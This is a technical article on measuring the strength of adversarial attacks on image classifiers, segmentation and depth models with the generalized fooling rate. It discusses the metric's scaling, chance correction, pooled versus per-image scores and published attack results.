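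Diochnos and colleagues worked out a case in which the second condition fails. The inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct answer is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. The model applies the same kind of rule but may check the wrong bits. Robustness is the average number of bits the attacker must flip to succeed. Under the prediction-change definition, a model that checks h bits has a robustness of h/2 + 2⁻ʰ.

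Suppose the correct answer depends on ten bits, and the model checks those ten and 90 others. The correct answer and the model's answer are both almost always "no", so the model is right about 99.9% of the time. Changing the model's output takes an average of 50 bit flips. An attacker can cause an error with only about five, by setting the ten relevant bits to 1, because the correct answer becomes "yes" while the model still returns "no". Under a prediction-change measure, this would count as a failed attack, since the output stayed the same.

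A perfect model would check only the ten relevant bits. Its output changes after about five flips on average, so it looks ten times less robust than the flawed model when robustness is measured by prediction change. But its output changes only when the correct answer does, so no number of flips can make it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition as the default. This definition requires the correct answer for every perturbed input, which for photographs usually means assuming that the original annotation still holds.

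## What dividing by the metric's range does

Whatever unit a metric uses, dividing by R puts it on a scale from 0%, for identical outputs, to 100%, for a score at the metric's minimum of 0. Values between those ends depend on the metric, even when two metrics have the same range. The Dice score, another common measure of overlap, divides twice the number of shared pixels by the sum of the two maps' pixel counts for a class. Suppose the clean and perturbed maps each label 100 pixels as road and have 80 of them in common. The IoU for road is 80/120, or 0.67, and the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.8. GFR is therefore 33% with IoU and 20% with Dice, although both metrics run from 0 to 1. For a single class, the two metrics always put two attacks in the same order of damage, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice rises whenever IoU does.

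### Errors with no upper limit

Many depth estimation metrics have no R to divide by. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) defines five metrics: mean absolute error, root mean square error (RMSE), absolute relative error, squared relative error and threshold accuracy. Only threshold accuracy has an upper limit, so it is the only one that fits the GFR formula as it stands.

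RMSE is nevertheless a popular measure of robustness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020), a larger RMSE against the ground truth means a stronger attack. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also computes RMSE on perturbed images, with smaller values meaning more accurate depth. Neither paper needs RMSE to have an upper limit, because both report the error itself.

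Using RMSE as M reverses the scale, so larger errors get lower scores, and removes its lower bound. With R = 10 metres, harmless noise that produces an RMSE of 0.5 metres between the clean and perturbed depth maps gets a GFR of 95%. An attack that produces an RMSE of 9 metres gets 10%, and one that produces an RMSE of 12 metres gets −20%.

The July 2018 version of the GFR paper tabulates GFR on depth models only for threshold accuracy, and gives absolute relative error and RMSE as plain errors against the ground truth. But Chaubey and colleagues write in their survey that Mopuri and colleagues reported GFR for all three. The survey repeats the formula and describes R as the range of M. That range is infinite for RMSE, so computing GFR(RMSE) would require a further rule.

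### Choosing a cap

One such rule is to choose a cap C and treat every error above it as equal to C. If E is the error, the score M = C − min(E, C) runs from 0 to C, and

GFR = min(E, C) / C

A higher rate now means a larger change in the output. Identical outputs get 0%, and the result is the same whether the cap is 80 metres or 80,000 millimetres. But Mopuri and colleagues don't propose a cap, and the choice of C can change which attack looks worse.

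Suppose attack A moves the predicted distance of every pixel by 4 metres. Attack B moves a fifth of the pixels by 30 metres and leaves the rest alone. The researcher caps the gap at each pixel, averages over the pixels and divides by the cap:

| Cap | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 40% | 20% |
| 40 metres | 10% | 15% |

With the lower cap, A looks twice as damaging as B because each of B's 30-metre shifts counts as only 10 metres. Raising the cap puts B ahead, even though the model and the attacks are the same.

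The result also depends on whether the researcher caps the individual pixels or their average. The uncapped averages are 4 metres for A and 6 metres for B. If she caps these averages, B scores higher with either cap, at 60% against 40% or 15% against 10%. A paper that reports a capped GFR therefore has to state both the cap and where in the calculation it applies.

A smooth conversion such as M = 1/(1 + E) needs no cap, but it makes the GFR depend on the units of E again. An error of 5 metres gives a score of 0.167 and a GFR of 83%, while the same error written as 0.005 kilometres gives a GFR of 0.5%. To avoid this, the researcher would have to divide E by a reference length first, and choosing that length is as arbitrary as choosing a cap.

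A physical limit is easier to defend. If a model can only return distances between 0 and 80 metres, no pixel's depth can change by more than 80 metres, so the absolute error has an upper limit of 80 metres.

### Metrics that can be negative

For a metric whose minimum isn't 0, the formula has to use both ends of the range:

GFR = (maximum − M) / (maximum − minimum)

Dividing by the metric's range gives the same result as the original formula when the metric's minimum is 0. For a correlation r that ranges from −1 to 1, such as Kendall's tau for rankings, the fooling rate becomes (1 − r)/2. A completely reversed ranking then has a fooling rate of 100%, instead of 200% under the original formula.

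Dividing by the range also lowers the score for unrelated outputs, such as a ranking and a thoroughly scrambled version of it. Their correlation is about 0, so they get a GFR of about 50%, where the original formula with R = 1 would have given them about 100%. Whether the lower score is appropriate depends on the use. For someone who reads the first ten results, a reversed list is worse than a scrambled one because it puts the least relevant items there. But a scrambled list is already useless, and a GFR of 50% doesn't make that clear.

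The same idea applies to errors with an upper limit. Replacing the maximum with the best possible value and the minimum with the worst gives (best − M) / (best − worst). For the depth model limited to 80 metres, the best absolute error is 0 and the worst is 80, so an average shift of 8 metres gives (0 − 8) / (0 − 80), or 10%.

### Ranges that no attack can reach

Even a correct theoretical range can be wider than anything an attacker can achieve, because the largest possible shift depends on the input as well as the metric. Suppose the depth model's clean prediction puts every pixel at 20 metres. The most damaging output it could return is 80 metres everywhere, a shift of 60 metres, or 75% of the 80-metre range. If the clean prediction puts every pixel at 40 metres, the largest possible shift is only 50% of the range, because the prediction can't move by more than 40 metres in either direction.

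Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this. An attack that shifts the first image's distances by an average of 15 metres has a GFR of 19%, but it does 25% of the possible damage. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare two networks, includes a correction of this kind for labels, called min-max-normalised disagreement. It measures where the observed disagreement falls between the smallest and largest possible values. Mopuri and colleagues make no such correction to GFR.

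The range the survey gives for the Geometry Score is also far too wide. This metric compares the shapes of two sets of points by counting their holes. For each number of holes up to a chosen limit, it takes the estimated probability that a shape has that many holes, then adds up the squared differences between the two shapes' probabilities. The survey gives the range as 0 to the chosen limit, usually 100. But each shape's probabilities add up to at most 1, so the sum of squared differences can't exceed 2. Dividing by R = 100 would give two completely different shapes a score of at most 2%.

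### Agreement by chance

Outputs can also agree without being related. Suppose a factory's classifier labels 90% of photographs "sound" and 10% "faulty". After an attack, its labels have nothing to do with the photographs, but it uses the two labels in the same proportions as before. The clean and perturbed labels still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the photographs. GFR(Top-1) is 18%, although the classifier has become worthless. (Segmentation has a similar problem, because a map of nothing but background still agrees with the clean prediction wherever that was background.)

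An attack with a GFR of 15% has a large effect on this classifier, because it takes the classifier 15/18, or 83%, of the way to labels that are unrelated to the clean ones. An attack that swapped every label would reach 100%, so the 18% is a reference point and not a strict maximum.

Statisticians have long corrected for chance when they measure how well two raters agree. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is

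κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Treat the clean and perturbed labels as the two raters, so that 1 − Pₒ is GFR(Top-1). Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − κ = (1 − Pₒ) / (1 − Pₑ) = GFR(Top-1) / chance disagreement

Subtracting chance agreement, as kappa does, is thus the same as dividing GFR by the disagreement that chance alone would produce.

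*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a paper on how similarly language models answer in different languages, gives a small example of kappa. Two lists of six predictions agree on five, and the agreement expected by chance is 15/36, so kappa is 0.714. If these were a classifier's labels before and after an attack, GFR would be 1/6, or 16.7%. Dividing that by the disagreement expected by chance, 21/36, gives 28.6%, which is 1 − kappa.

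The correction changes what the number measures. An attack that makes the factory's classifier answer "sound" every time changes 10% of the labels, so its GFR is 10%. Observed and expected agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0 and the corrected value is 100%. An attack that makes the classifier answer "faulty" every time has a GFR of 90%, and its corrected value is also 100%. The corrected values are equal because in both cases the output no longer depends on the photograph. The GFRs differ because the attacks change different numbers of labels. A factory owner would want to know both values, since the attack with the lower GFR lets every faulty part through.

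Using a different notion of chance here would be a mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compare language models using CAPA, a measure that has the same form as kappa but bases expected agreement on accuracy. They point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right. CAPA runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

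Correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy makes sense when checking whether two models make the same mistakes. It is misleading for attacks, because a model that keeps giving the right answer under attack is stable, and its agreement with its own clean prediction isn't luck. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right on 95% of inputs both before and after an attack that changes 8% of its labels. The expected agreement based on accuracy is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, which leaves an expected disagreement of 9.5%. Dividing 8% by 9.5% gives a corrected value of 84%, even though the attack left 92% of the labels unchanged. The correction also requires the ground truth, which GFR was designed not to need.

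Kappa works for labels, where the expected agreement follows from how often each label occurs. For threshold accuracy or mean IoU, a researcher could estimate the expected agreement by comparing each perturbed output with the clean prediction for a different image. If these mismatched pairs have an average score of M₀, the corrected value is (R − M) / (R − M₀). This correction extends kappa's arithmetic to GFR and isn't part of the measure Mopuri and colleagues proposed.

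### Comparing classifiers, segmentation and depth

In the January 2018 version of their paper, Mopuri and colleagues wrote that GFR "can be compared across tasks". The July 2018 version omits the sentence. Their results allow a test of the claim, because they added noise of the same size to the inputs of all three kinds of model and also attacked all three with range-prior perturbations under the same size limit.

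| Models and metric | GFR with noise | GFR with attack | Attack divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, Top-1 accuracy | 8.4–12.9% | 37–92% | 4.1–7.7 |
| Four segmentation models, mean IoU | 8.8–14.3% | 36–87% | 4.0–6.1 |
| Two depth models, threshold accuracy | 0.4–2% | 23–48% | 24–57 |

The last column divides each model's GFR under attack by its GFR under noise. The ratio of 57 is imprecise because its denominator is rounded to 0.4%, but the ratio would be at least 50 even without rounding.

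Part of the similarity between the classifiers and the segmentation models comes from the choice of mean IoU, so it supports the claim less than it seems to. If the noise had affected all classes equally, using the Dice score would have changed the segmentation models' 8.8–14.3% to about 4.6–7.7%, and they would have looked more stable than any of the classifiers.

Taken at face value, the depth models' GFRs mean that noise affects these models far less than the others, and that the attack is weaker on them too. Relative to noise, however, the attack is several times stronger on the depth models than on any of the others. Whether depth estimation looks like the least or the most vulnerable task therefore depends on whether the attack is measured relative to noise.

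Differences between the networks probably don't explain this. Among VGG-family models, noise gives a GFR of 8.6% to 10.7% for the classifier VGG-16 and the two segmentation models, but only 0.4% for the depth model. But the datasets differ, and street scenes may be easier to process under noise than ImageNet's photographs.

A simpler explanation is the tolerance built into threshold accuracy. Suppose noise multiplies each predicted distance by a random factor, usually within about 5% of 1 (its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05). With the usual threshold of 1.25, almost no pixel changes enough to count, so GFR is practically 0%. With a threshold of 1.05, about a third of the pixels count, so GFR is 33%. Both versions of the metric run from 0 to 1, so dividing by the range doesn't remove this difference.

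The upper part of the scale isn't comparable either. If a classifier uses 1,000 categories equally often, labels unrelated to the clean ones agree with them on 0.1% of images, which is a GFR of 99.9%. For depth, the model that always predicts the training set's average scores 0.638 against the ground truth. If it agreed about as well with another model's clean predictions, the corresponding GFR would be only about 36%. The attack on the less affected depth model reached a GFR of 23%, well over half of what an output that ignores the image would get by that estimate. A classifier with a GFR of 23% would have kept more than three quarters of its labels.

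The other depth model reached 48%, so an attack can push predictions further from the clean ones than an uninformative map would be. Comparisons across tasks should therefore report each GFR with at least two reference values, one for random noise of the same size and one for an output that ignores the input.

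## Segmentation maps

Pixel accuracy and mean IoU, two common segmentation metrics, fit the GFR formula without a cap or any other adjustment. They can give very different GFRs for the same pair of maps, because pixel accuracy weights every pixel equally while mean IoU weights every class equally.

### Two metrics from one confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts the pixels for each combination of two labels. Its rows are normally the true classes and its columns the predicted ones. For GFR, the rows are the classes in the clean prediction and the columns are the classes in the perturbed output. Suppose a photograph of 1,000 pixels shows a rider, a horse and a dog, and a mild attack has this effect:

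| Clean prediction | → Background | → Horse | → Person | → Dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 700 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 730 |
| Horse | 30 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Person | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| Dog | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 780 | 140 | 70 | 10 | 1,000 |

The pixels on the diagonal kept their class. Pixel accuracy is their share of all pixels, (700 + 120 + 60 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.89, so GFR(pixel accuracy) is 1 − 0.89, or 11%.

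The IoU of a class is its diagonal count divided by the number of pixels that either map assigns to it. The denominator is the row total plus the column total minus the diagonal count, which would otherwise be counted twice. For the horse, IoU is 120 / (150 + 140 − 120), or 0.71. The mean IoU over the four classes is 0.626, so GFR(mean IoU) is 37.4%, more than three times the GFR for pixel accuracy.

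Mean IoU is a plain average over the classes, so GFR(mean IoU) is the average of the class GFRs. These are 13.6% for the background, 29.4% for the horse, 40% for the person and 66.7% for the dog. The dog lost the fewest pixels, 20, but adds the most to the average.

### A map that turns into background

The gap is widest when an attack erases every object. Suppose the clean map is the same as before, with 73% background, but the perturbed map is all background. The 730 background pixels keep their class and the other 270 change, so GFR(pixel accuracy) is 27%. The background's IoU is 730/1,000, or 0.73, and the other three classes each have an IoU of 0. Mean IoU is therefore 0.73/4, or about 0.18, and GFR(mean IoU) is about 82%. The two rates differ because the three objects cover only 27% of the pixels but account for three of the four IoUs in the average.

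If the average runs over all 21 classes that the model can assign, mean IoU is 0.73/21, or 0.035, and GFR is 96.5%. For a single photograph, this average is wrong because it counts absent classes as 0, which inflates GFR even without an attack. But 96.5% is correct if the 73% refers to a whole dataset whose clean maps together contain every class, because all 20 object classes then fall to an IoU of 0.

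The example is close to real data. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set of Pascal VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes. If an attack made a model return a blank map for every photograph in that set, the GFR(pixel accuracy) would be only about 26%, assuming the model's clean maps had the same share of background.

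An attack can also change the same number of pixels but lower mean IoU far less. Suppose it leaves all three objects intact and relabels 270 background pixels as horse. GFR(pixel accuracy) is again 27%. The IoU falls to 0.63 for the background and 0.36 for the horse but stays at 1 for the person and the dog. GFR(mean IoU) is therefore 25%, compared with 82% for the blank map.

Some researchers leave background pixels out of the evaluation. With GFR, this would mean dropping every pixel that the clean prediction labels as background. The blank map would then get a GFR of 100% by either metric, as it should if only the objects matter. But the attack that relabels 270 background pixels as horse would get 0%, because it changes only dropped pixels.

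### The 2018 results

Mopuri and colleagues reported GFR on segmentation models only for mean IoU. They tested four networks trained on Pascal VOC images: FCN-Alex, built on the classifier AlexNet; FCN-8s-VGG and DL-VGG, both built on VGG-16; and DL-RN101, built on ResNet-101. They used the same size limit of 10 and the same 736 validation images as in the test with random noise. The table gives GFR(mean IoU) in percent for each variant of their attack.

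| Network | No data | Range prior | All training images | Images with less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 80.15 | 86.57 | 85.96 | 89.61 |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 49.42 | 55.04 | 61.15 | 67.19 |
| DL-VGG | 55.90 | 58.96 | 44.82 | 66.68 |
| DL-RN101 | 37.06 | 35.6 | 58.62 | 56.61 |

All of these values are far above the 8.8–14.3% for random noise. The highest, 89.61% for FCN-Alex, is not far below the 96.5% that a blank map would get on data with this much background.

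Mopuri and colleagues write that GFR rises steadily as the attacker uses more information about the training data. Their results show this only for FCN-8s-VGG. For DL-VGG, the perturbation optimised on all training images was the weakest of the four, 11 points below the one optimised on no data.

They blame the background, which dominates the full training set and leaves the perturbation less able to disrupt objects. Mean IoU gives little credit for corrupting the background, since it is one class of 21. Even if its IoU fell from 1 to 0, that alone would add less than 5 points to GFR. (Background pixels that turn into objects also lower the objects' IoU, so the full effect can be larger.)

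Background covers 33.5% of the pixels in the set with less background, about half as much as in the other set. Switching to this set raised GFR for three of the four networks and lowered it by two percentage points for the fourth, DL-RN101. DL-VGG had the largest increase, from 44.82% to 66.68%.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the second set is also only about a quarter as large and its objects must fill more of the picture. A fairer comparison would have used the same number of images drawn at random from the full set. Pixel accuracy would have provided another test, since most of its weight is on background pixels. If the perturbations from the full set mainly disturb the background, they should do relatively better by that metric.

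These GFRs are also well below what a stronger attacker could achieve on some of the networks. The best universal perturbation against FCN-8s-VGG reduced its mean IoU against the ground truth to 28.05 points. Mopuri and colleagues cite an attack by Xie and colleagues that reduced it to 4.02 by computing a new perturbation for every image.

### Attack losses that favour one metric

An attacker can shift an attack towards objects indirectly, by replacing the training images, or directly, through the loss she maximises.

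The usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates how a small change to each colour value would affect the loss, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, clips the perturbation to the size limit and repeats. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For segmentation, the attacker can add up the cross-entropy over all pixels.

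Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* why this works poorly. The more confidently wrong a pixel becomes, the more it influences the next step. This is harmless with a single label, because the attack has succeeded once that label is wrong. But a segmentation map has more than 100,000 labels, so the attacker wastes much of her limited perturbation on making wrong pixels more wrong while others are still correct.

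One remedy, SegPGD (Gu et al., 2022), gives correct pixels more weight than wrong ones at first and evens out the weights over the iterations. CosPGD (Agnihotri and Keuper, 2023) multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's class scores and the correct answer, so pixels that are still nearly right count most. Croce and colleagues try both dropping wrong pixels from the loss and replacing cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With this divergence, a pixel's influence on the next step falls to zero as the model becomes confidently wrong about it.

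None of these weights depends on how common a class is, so the losses suit pixel accuracy better than mean IoU. Attacking mean IoU directly is impractical because researchers usually compute it over all test images together, and an attacker works on one image at a time. Croce and colleagues therefore attack an upper bound. For a class s with N pixels in the ground truth, of which T are labelled correctly,

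IoU of s = T / (N + pixels wrongly labelled as s) ≤ T / N

The right-hand side is the class's accuracy, so averaging over the classes shows that mean IoU can't exceed mean class accuracy. Each correct pixel adds to that mean in proportion to 1/N, so the attacker can divide each pixel's loss by the size of its class. If the photograph with the horse were the whole dataset, a dog pixel would count 24 times as much as a background pixel. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set and combine this weighting with the loss that ignores misclassified pixels.

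The next table shows how these choices affect a model that Croce and colleagues trained to resist attacks. The size limit is 8/255, and both scores are percentages measured against the ground truth on Pascal VOC. SEA runs an ensemble of their attacks and keeps the most damaging result.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 75.9 |
| CosPGD | 77.8 | 47.3 |
| SegPGD | 74.2 | 41.4 |
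| Jensen–Shannon loss | 73.9 | 41.3 |
| Class-balanced loss | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| SEA | 71.7 | 34.6 |

The class-balanced loss is the strongest single attack by mean IoU, but by pixel accuracy it is barely stronger than CosPGD, the weakest. The Jensen–Shannon loss is the strongest single attack by pixel accuracy. So a researcher who reports one perturbation with both metrics has probably found a reasonable lower bound on vulnerability for one metric and a loose one for the other.

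CosPGD's position is surprising because Agnihotri and Keuper had found it considerably stronger than SegPGD on two networks, UNet and PSPNet. Croce and colleagues ran every attack for 300 iterations on 18 combinations of model and size limit, and CosPGD was never stronger than SegPGD. The two papers used different networks and settings, so their results don't show what caused the reversal.

All these losses compare the output with the ground truth, whereas GFR compares it with the clean prediction. If the model mislabels a cat as a dog on the clean image, a loss that drops misclassified pixels gives the attacker no incentive to change the cat's label. Its pixels may stay labelled as dog, which GFR counts as agreement. To maximise GFR, the attacker should replace the ground truth with the clean prediction, both as the target and when counting class sizes. The difference is small for a model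 with 93% pixel accuracy but could be large for a weak one.

### Pooled and per-image scores

The mean IoU in the last table pools the pixels of all images before it divides. Halmosi and colleagues compare this with a mean IoU that they calculate for each image and then average. For N images and C classes, write Aᵢ꜀ for the number of pixels that both maps of image i assign to class c, and Uᵢ꜀ for the number that either map assigns to it:

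pooled mean IoU = (1/C) × Σ꜀ (Σᵢ Aᵢ꜀ / Σᵢ Uᵢ꜀)

per-image mean IoU = (1/N) × Σᵢ (average of Aᵢ꜀ / Uᵢ꜀ over the classes in image i)

In the pooled version, large objects dominate the score for their class. Suppose ten photographs each contain one bird, which covers 100,000 pixels in the first photograph and 1,000 in each of the others. If an attack erases only the nine small birds, the pooled IoU for birds is 100,000/109,000, which gives a GFR of 8%, although the bird has disappeared from 90% of the photographs. If the attack erases only the large bird, the GFR is 92%, although the other nine photographs are untouched.

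Pooled GFR therefore doesn't measure the share of fooled images, although GFR does for classifiers. It also can't be written as an average over images, because each image's effect on the result depends on how many pixels of the same class the others contain. Computing GFR for each image and then averaging removes this dependence. For birds alone, the per-image GFR is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. But the per-image average usually measures average damage rather than the share of fooled images. A GFR of 50% could mean that half the maps changed completely or that every map changed by half. To report a share of fooled images, a researcher would have to choose how much change counts as fooling.

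### Models that are robust by only one metric

Halmosi and colleagues used both versions of mean IoU to re-examine models that earlier papers had presented as robust. These models had gone through adversarial training, in which the training images contain perturbations computed against the current state of the model. The researchers ran ten attacks on every validation image, with a size limit of 8/255, and kept the result with the lowest score for each image. That score was pixel accuracy when they were measuring pixel accuracy, and the image's own mean IoU when they were measuring either version of mean IoU.

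Models trained on half clean and half perturbed images had a pixel accuracy of at most 0.51% under attack. Models trained only on perturbed images did better, but how much better depends on the metric. The table compares two of them on Pascal VOC. SEA-AT-Tiny is one of Croce and colleagues' models, and SegPGD-AT-100 is a PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained on SegPGD perturbations. Each cell gives the percentage score against the ground truth before and after the attack.

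| Model | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mean IoU | Per-image mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-AT-Tiny | 92.75 → 71.84 | 72.09 → 32.79 | 74.07 → 13.20 |
| SegPGD-AT-100 | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |

Under attack, SEA-AT-Tiny's pooled mean IoU is more than five times that of SegPGD-AT-100, but their per-image mean IoUs are practically equal. SEA-AT-Tiny keeps 77% of its clean pixel accuracy under attack but only 18% of its clean per-image mean IoU.

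These are post-attack scores, but they put limits on GFR. By the triangle inequality, GFR is at least as large as the drop in score, so for SEA-AT-Tiny GFR(pixel accuracy) is at least 21% and GFR(pooled mean IoU) is at least 39%. Because the model makes few errors on clean images, the inequality also caps GFR(pixel accuracy) at 35%. This is below the minimum for pooled mean IoU, so the model's GFR would also depend on the choice of metric.

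Most of SegPGD-AT-100's accuracy under attack comes from background pixels. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background, that accuracy fell from 46.15% to 9.06%. Even on clean images, the model labelled only 38.46% of object pixels correctly.

They suggest that training led SEA-AT-Tiny and its larger counterpart to preserve large objects rather than small ones. In their two example photographs of birds, the attacks completely erase the small birds from the segmentation maps, but much of the large bird remains, especially in SEA-AT-Tiny's map. Losing small objects like these barely lowers pooled mean IoU.

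Small objects probably don't explain the whole fall. In the supplementary results for SEA-AT-Tiny, one of the ten attacks leaves pixel accuracy at 92.37% and pooled mean IoU at 69.07%, both close to their clean values, but per-image mean IoU falls from 74.07% to 20.02%. If the model labels the background correctly and misses the only object in an image, that image's mean IoU is still nearly 50%. For missed objects alone to bring it down to 20%, a typical image would have to contain about four kinds of object, and the model would have to miss all of them. That is hard to reconcile with a pixel accuracy of 92%.

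Stray pixels may explain the published figures. Suppose the clean map of an image contains only background and a bird, and the perturbed map is the same except for three pixels, which turn into a sofa, a bus and a cow. Each new class has an IoU of 0, so mean IoU falls from 2/2 to about 2/5, which gives a per-image GFR of about 60%. A difference in how the software scored clean and attacked maps could also explain the figures, so the cause remains uncertain.

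Averaging only over the classes in the clean map would stop stray pixels from having this effect, but then the drop in performance could exceed GFR. Pooling avoids both problems because a few stray sofa pixels hardly matter among all the sofa pixels in a dataset. However, it also hides changes to the small birds. Reporting both pooled and per-image GFR, along with the rule for absent classes, helps readers notice either effect.

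### No attack is strongest everywhere

The ten attacks also differed in which models they damaged most. Halmosi and colleagues show that one attack produced the lowest mean IoU on 49.5% of the Pascal VOC images when used on a normally trained PSPNet. It did so on only 2.9% of the images against the larger of Croce and colleagues' two models, where another attack led with 42.2%. A ranking of models by GFR under a single attack may therefore partly reflect how well that attack works on each model.

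Keeping the worst result for each image also gives a tighter bound than any single attack. For one adversarially trained model on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the best individual attack reduced the per-image mean IoU to 17.15%, and the combination reduced it to 15.86%. GFR could be computed the same way, using the perturbation that moves each image's output furthest from the clean prediction. The result would measure attacks tailored to each image, so it wouldn't be comparable with the GFR of a universal perturbation.

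Larger benchmarks have to use fewer attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 segmentation models and four datasets, and measures each model's reliability as its lowest mean IoU against the ground truth under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, with 20 iterations each. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, almost all the models fail completely, so their scores are too close together to show which properties make a model more robust. With a Euclidean-norm limit, the scores differ more, and models that perform better on clean images also tend to be more robust.

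The benchmark also reports that mean IoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy are strongly correlated. This doesn't conflict with the results for SEA-AT-Tiny. Across many models, those that score well on one of these metrics tend to score well on the others, but two particular models or attacks can still rank differently depending on the metric. Also, per-image mean IoU, which revealed the weakness of SEA-AT-Tiny, is not one of the three.

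GFR can't be recovered from such benchmark scores, because two perturbed maps with the same mean IoU against the ground truth can differ from the clean map by different amounts. Measuring it requires comparing the clean and perturbed maps directly. For a model that fails completely, GFR would be at least as high as the clean mean IoU, so a clean mean IoU of 50 points would only place GFR between 50% and 100%.

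### Attacks on a single class

Even a well-chosen average can miss an attack that targets one class. The second attack by Metzen and colleagues tries to erase pedestrians. It aims for a map in which each pedestrian pixel takes the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, so that the person blends into the road or wall behind and the rest of the scene is unchanged. Halmosi and colleagues mention later work by Chen and colleagues with a similar aim, in which the attacker deletes parts of the scene but the map still makes sense.

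Suppose pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels in the clean maps, and an attack erases them all without changing any other pixels. GFR(pixel accuracy) is 1%. Metzen and colleagues' model distinguishes 19 classes, so GFR(mean IoU) is about 1/19, or a little over 5%, including the slight loss in neighbouring classes. Both values are below the 8.8–14.3% that harmless noise produced on the Pascal VOC models, even though the GFR for the pedestrian class alone is 100%.

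A universal perturbation isn't that precise. The one by Metzen and colleagues changed 92% of the pedestrian pixels but also 14% of the others. If pedestrians again cover 1% of the pixels, GFR(pixel accuracy) is 14.8%, and almost all of it comes from pixels that the attacker wanted to leave alone. A better attack would change fewer of those pixels and so have a lower GFR. Perturbations computed separately for each image came close to erasing the pedestrians and preserving everything else.

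The trade-off depends on the attacker's loss. With equal weight on every pixel, Metzen and colleagues erased only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the rest, because most of the loss came from pixels that were supposed to stay the same. They erased 92% of the pedestrian pixels by giving those pixels a weight of 0.9999 and the others 0.0001. With the same assumption about pedestrians, the equally weighted attack has a GFR(pixel accuracy) of about 4%. In this case, the overall GFR ranks the two attacks correctly, but mainly because the better one changes more of the other pixels.

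Calculating a per-class GFR takes no extra model runs, since the confusion matrix already contains the counts. For Metzen and colleagues' perturbation, the pedestrian GFR based on IoU is at least 92%, because at most 8% of the original pedestrian pixels keep their label and any new pedestrian pixels elsewhere would lower IoU further.

IoU does not distinguish between lost and added pixels. Suppose the clean map has 100 pedestrian pixels. An attack that erases 92 of them leaves an IoU of 8/100, or 0.08. An attack that keeps all 100 and adds 1,150 false ones gives an IoU of 100/1,250, which is also 0.08. The pedestrian GFR is 92% in both cases, but the first attack could make a car hit someone, while the second could make it brake when no one is there. The pedestrian row of the confusion matrix distinguishes the two attacks because it shows how many of the original pedestrian pixels changed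 class and what they became.

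## Depth maps

A depth metric has to combine how many pixels change in predicted depth with how large those changes are. The usual metrics do this so differently that they can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

### Four common metrics

Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, trained an early deep network for estimating depth from one photograph. They scored it with metrics that researchers still use, and *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) calls them standard. For a pixel with predicted depth p and reference depth d, the four most relevant here are

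threshold accuracy = share of pixels with max(p/d, d/p) < 1.25

absolute relative error = average of |p − d| / d

squared relative error = average of (p − d)² / d

RMSE = √(average of (p − d)²)

In GFR, d is the depth the model predicts for a pixel in the clean image. Only threshold accuracy can be used in the formula unchanged, because the three error metrics increase as the attack does more damage and have no upper limit.

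Eigen and colleagues define the threshold of 1.25 as a ratio between predicted and true depth. Mopuri and colleagues call it "1.25 units", which sounds like a difference of 1.25 metres, but their results only make sense if it is a ratio, since they also give accuracies for 1.25² and 1.25³. Under the ratio, a prediction for an object 60 metres away can be almost 15 metres too far and still count as accurate, while one for an object 4 metres away must be less than 1 metre too far.

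Threshold accuracy also stays the same if the clean and perturbed maps are swapped, because a ratio treats both directions alike. The relative errors depend on the direction. Changing a pixel's depth from 10 metres to 40 gives an absolute relative error of 3, while changing it from 40 to 10 gives 0.75. An attack that increases depth therefore looks stronger by this metric than one that decreases it by the same factor.

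### Three perturbations of a flat scene

Suppose the clean prediction puts every pixel of a flat wall at 10 metres, and three perturbations change it as follows:

| Perturbation | GFR(threshold accuracy) | Absolute relative error | Squared relative error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half the pixels move to 13 m | 50% | 0.15 | 0.45 m | 2.1 m |
| B: a fifth of the pixels move to 40 m | 20% | 0.60 | 18 m | 13.4 m |
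| C: every pixel moves to 12.4 m | 0% | 0.24 | 0.58 m | 2.4 m |

GFR ranks A first, then B, then C, but all three errors rank B first, then C, then A. A scores well on GFR because its ratio, 13/10, is just above the threshold, while C scores 0% because its ratio, 12.4/10, is just below it. If C moved the wall another 10 centimetres, its GFR would rise to 100%.

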